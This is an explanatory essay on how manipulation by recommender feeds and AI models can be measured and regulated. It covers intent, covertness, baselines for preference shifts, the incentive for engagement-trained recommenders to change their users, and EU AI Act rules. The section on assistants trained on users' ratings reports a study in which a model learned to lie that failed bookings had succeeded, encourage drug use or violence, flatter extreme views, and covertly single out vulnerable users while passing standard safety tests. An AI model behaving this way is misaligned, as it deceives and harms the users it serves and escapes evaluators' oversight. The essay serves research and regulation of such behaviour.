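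A system has intent, in this sense, if its behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. This definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it doesn't excuse the designers. It distinguishes systematic manipulation from accidents, such as one manipulative message among many that a system tries at random. Researchers could test for intent by changing which content influences users. For example, if angry clips stopped influencing simulated users and sad clips started to, a feed that switched to sad clips would seem to be selecting for influence.

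Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Users' reports of what they noticed are weak evidence, because users may misunderstand the system and the question itself may lead them to say they noticed something. A better test would be to tell a random half of users what the system is trying to do and measure whether their beliefs change less than the other half's. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly uses shifts in belief to evaluate an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. But a gambler may know exactly how an app keeps her playing and still be unable to stop, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying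 manipulation too closely to covertness.

Of the criteria for manipulation, the trials described earlier help most with judging harm. On one account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A trial can estimate what would have happened without the action, but not which outcome is better. Influence that bypasses deliberation can also do good. For example, making donation the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, largely because people tend to leave defaults unchanged.

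### What to compare the shift with

To judge whether Dana would have been better off without the feed, someone has to decide what she would have had instead. In the earlier example, her support for tighter borders rose from 5.0 to 6.5 in six weeks, and would have reached 6.2 with a chronological feed. Suppose it would have reached 5.6 with clips picked at random. With no feed, suppose she would have watched more television news and her support would have reached 6.7.

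| Baseline | Dana's support on that baseline | Shift attributed to the feed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her views at the start | 5.0 | +1.5 | People change anyway |
| Random clips | 5.6 | +0.9 | Few people would choose such a feed |
| Chronological feed | 6.2 | +0.3 | May include accounts she followed because of the algorithm |
| No feed | 6.7 | −0.2 | Depends on what replaces the feed |

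All four figures can be correct, yet they disagree even about the direction of the shift.

Another option is to compare Dana's preferences with those she would have developed "naturally". In the ideal version that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe, she would have access to all content, the ability to take it in, and full control over how her preferences change. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as an approximation. Random recommendations remove the recommender's influence over what people see, but people still can't take in everything.

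Natural development is one of their "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that they trust not to be especially problematic. Initial preferences are another. They measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift by

D = Σₜ E[v(xₜ, uₜ) − v(xₜ, sₜ)]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step *t*, uₜ is her preferences at that step, sₜ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift, and v is an item's value to someone with given preferences. D is large if users choose items they would not have valued under the safe shift.

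With initial preferences as the safe shift, their published totals give D = 7.57 for the recommender that maximised long-term engagement, 3.72 for the one that maximised immediate engagement, and −0.93 for the one with a penalty. The last value is negative because that recommender's items suited users' initial preferences better than their later ones. Since D can be negative, it isn't a true distance. It can also miss large changes. If Dana's politics changed completely but the feed showed her only cooking clips, which she likes as much as ever, D would be zero.

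Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the change in preferences directly. Let θₜ be a user's preferences at time *t*, π the system's policy and π₀ a reference policy. The divergence between them is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every *t*

B is a budget for total influence over a fixed period, and δ_max is a limit at each step. Suppose a feed moves Dana 0.05 points further from the reference each week. The gap is 0.05 after one week and 0.30 after six, and the six weekly gaps sum to 1.05. With B = 1 and δ_max = 0.4, the feed stays within the weekly limit but exceeds the budget in week six. If the gap then stayed at 0.30, it would add another 0.30 to the sum every week, so the budget means little unless the period and the interval between measurements are fixed.

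The formula has two other weaknesses. δ_max limits the size of the gap, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran intend, so a feed could move Dana by 0.4 points in one week and still comply. The formula also averages preferences before comparing them, so a regulator who averaged over all users could miss polarisation, as with the cumulative effect.

A bound also treats improvement and damage alike, so Kanwal and Tran add a test of reflective endorsement, which is whether a person, looking back from the end of the period, approves of how things went. But the system may have changed the person making the judgement. Someone whose feed drew them into a conspiracy theory may be grateful for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest also asking people in advance, for example how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. In a randomised trial, researchers could also describe the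 change to the comparison group, who were similar at the start but did not use the system, and ask whether they would want it to happen to them.

### The objection that no baseline is neutral

Choosing any baseline in the table favours some outcome. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what should follow if people's "natural" development would have made them more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised. In the last case, a recommender that reduced their polarisation would count as interfering. Kanwal and Tran similarly accept that with addiction, discrimination and violence, leaving people on their existing path may be worse than intervening.

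One response is to use several baselines. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues combine initial preferences and natural development in their penalty to avoid relying on either alone. If a shift is large and in the same direction on every reasonable baseline, the choice between them matters less. In Dana's case the baselines give different results, which is a reason to be cautious about accusing the feed of manipulation based on her views alone.

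The comparison is easier to defend as a way to flag policies for investigation than as proof that they are harmful, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use safe shifts only to flag. They accept that this will flag some harmless policies, because no list of safe shifts is complete. They add that ignoring preference shifts is not neutral, since designing a recommender to maximise engagement implicitly treats those shifts as harmless.

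Kanwal and Tran propose choosing the baseline openly and fitting it to the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its students with students taught by a human tutor. The choice still isn't neutral, but other people can see it and dispute it.

Some researchers avoid baselines by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. By that definition, the maths software would be manipulative, and so would even a recommender that someone had asked to get her interested in maths. A more promising way to reduce reliance on baselines is to look at how a system came to influence people, and whether it hid that influence from them.

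### Why long-term engagement rewards changing people

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that training a recommender on long-term engagement creates an incentive to change its users. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. A recommender rewarded for clicks is therefore also rewarded for later clicks that result from changing the user's opinions.

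Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, but right-wing articles annoy her and push her further left. A recommender that shows her ten right-wing articles instead of ten left-wing ones loses an average of three clicks. If those articles raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the next fifteen left-wing articles bring an average of 5.25 extra clicks. A system that counts all these clicks gains more than it loses by annoying her. If it counts only the clicks on the next five articles, it gains 1.75, which is less than the three it lost.

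Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with simulated users who responded this way to opposing articles. Each user received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter to identify a user's politics, the second quarter to show mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half to show mostly articles from the user's own side. It also did this to partisan users it was not trained on, but not to centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

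A much simpler recommender, which tried sources at random and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards, so engagement figures alone might not be enough to tell which of the two a company was running. But the researchers built the polarising reaction into their simulated users. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such a reaction, but not that real users have it or that real recommenders exploit it.

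Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with users and one that does. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. This definition gives "acting on an incentive" an exact meaning, but applying it requires retraining the system on simulated users whose preferences don't change. It would also cover the maths software, which chooses exercises because they change students.

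Rewarding only immediate engagement reduces the incentive to manipulate users but may not remove it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders, and keep the versions that do best for the business. This selection could favour long-term manipulation even if each version is trained only to maximise immediate engagement.

### Assistants trained on users' ratings

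Assistants can acquire similar incentives if companies train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways of earning good ratings:

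- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- When users wanted encouragement for drug use or violence, it gave it.
- When users were unsure about a harmful action that they would enjoy at first, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

In another experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers made these users fairly easy to recognise by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. All the ratings were simulated, so the results don't show how often real ratings have this effect.

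This kind of targeting would be hard to detect with the methods in earlier sections. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by one SD and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, too small for the covert chatbot trial to detect reliably. Standard tests of the model may miss it too. Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

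The experiment also provides evidence about intent. When the researchers let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever training had rewarded. A model's behaviour may therefore be manipulative even if its written reasoning contains no plan to manipulate.

### Two cases

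X's algorithmic feed and the covert chatbot that argued about basic income are almost opposites under the four criteria.

| Criterion | X's algorithmic feed | Covert chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Plausible, since the feed raised engagement, but nobody has shown that changing attitudes raised it further | None from training; the researchers supplied the goal |
| Intent | Not shown | Clear, from the researchers' written instructions |
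| Covertness | Users knew that an algorithm chose posts, but probably not how it might affect their politics | High, although participants knew they might encounter persuasion |
| Harm | Attitudes shifted by 0.12 SD; whether that is harmful is a political question | Attitudes shifted by about 0.03 SD, on a policy people reasonably disagree about |

The shift on X could be a by-product of ranking posts by how much people engage with them. To establish intent, researchers would need access to the ranking system to test whether it favours posts because of how they affect users' later behaviour. Another seven-week trial of attitudes, however large, wouldn't answer that question.

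*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective, and the chatbot fits that definition. It is less clear whether the chatbot succeeded in manipulating people, because the estimated effect was close to zero. A failed attempt can still be wrong, and the same instruction might work better on another topic. But anyone whose definition of manipulation requires harm would have little basis for calling this chatbot manipulative.

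### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation only when certain techniques have, or are reasonably likely to have, serious consequences. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

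According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques also covers systems that learn such techniques by themselves, for example by gaming human feedback, even if no person planned the manipulation. The models that Williams and colleagues trained are close to this description. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so concealment isn't always necessary.

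To show distortion, a regulator would need evidence about decisions, such as buying something, stopping a medicine or voting. A change on an attitude scale alone would not be enough. A randomised trial could supply this evidence for a group without identifying the individuals affected. If 8% of people with one assistant took out an expensive loan and 5% of people with another did, the first assistant led to about three more loans per 100 users than the second. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant caused the extra loans by impairing users' judgement, and not by telling them about a loan they were glad to have.

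The required proof may be less demanding than this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the Act treats distortion much as EU consumer law does, under which a practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision. A regulator might also be able to use a company's instructions to its model as evidence, because the Act uses the word "objective". But the influence must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion. Under *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

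Harm may be the hardest condition to meet. The guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and the regulator must consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Small harms across many conversations can count together, because the preamble, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes harms "accumulated over time". But a shift in political opinion doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

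On the published evidence, neither case would meet these conditions. The X trial found a change in attitudes but identified no manipulative technique, distorted decision or significant harm. The chatbot's instructions might count as a manipulative technique, but the chatbot had only a tiny effect and the trial found no serious harm. Both trials also took place in the United States, and the Act excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. A company that gave a commercial assistant the same instructions would not have that exemption.

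The ban is more likely to apply to assistants that encourage self-harm or exploit a user's dependence. The European Commission says in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the most harmful therapy chatbots and addictive designs may already fall under Article 5. The Commission had little experience to draw on when it published the report in May 2026. The ban had applied since February 2025, but its enforcement rules were not due to take effect until August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.
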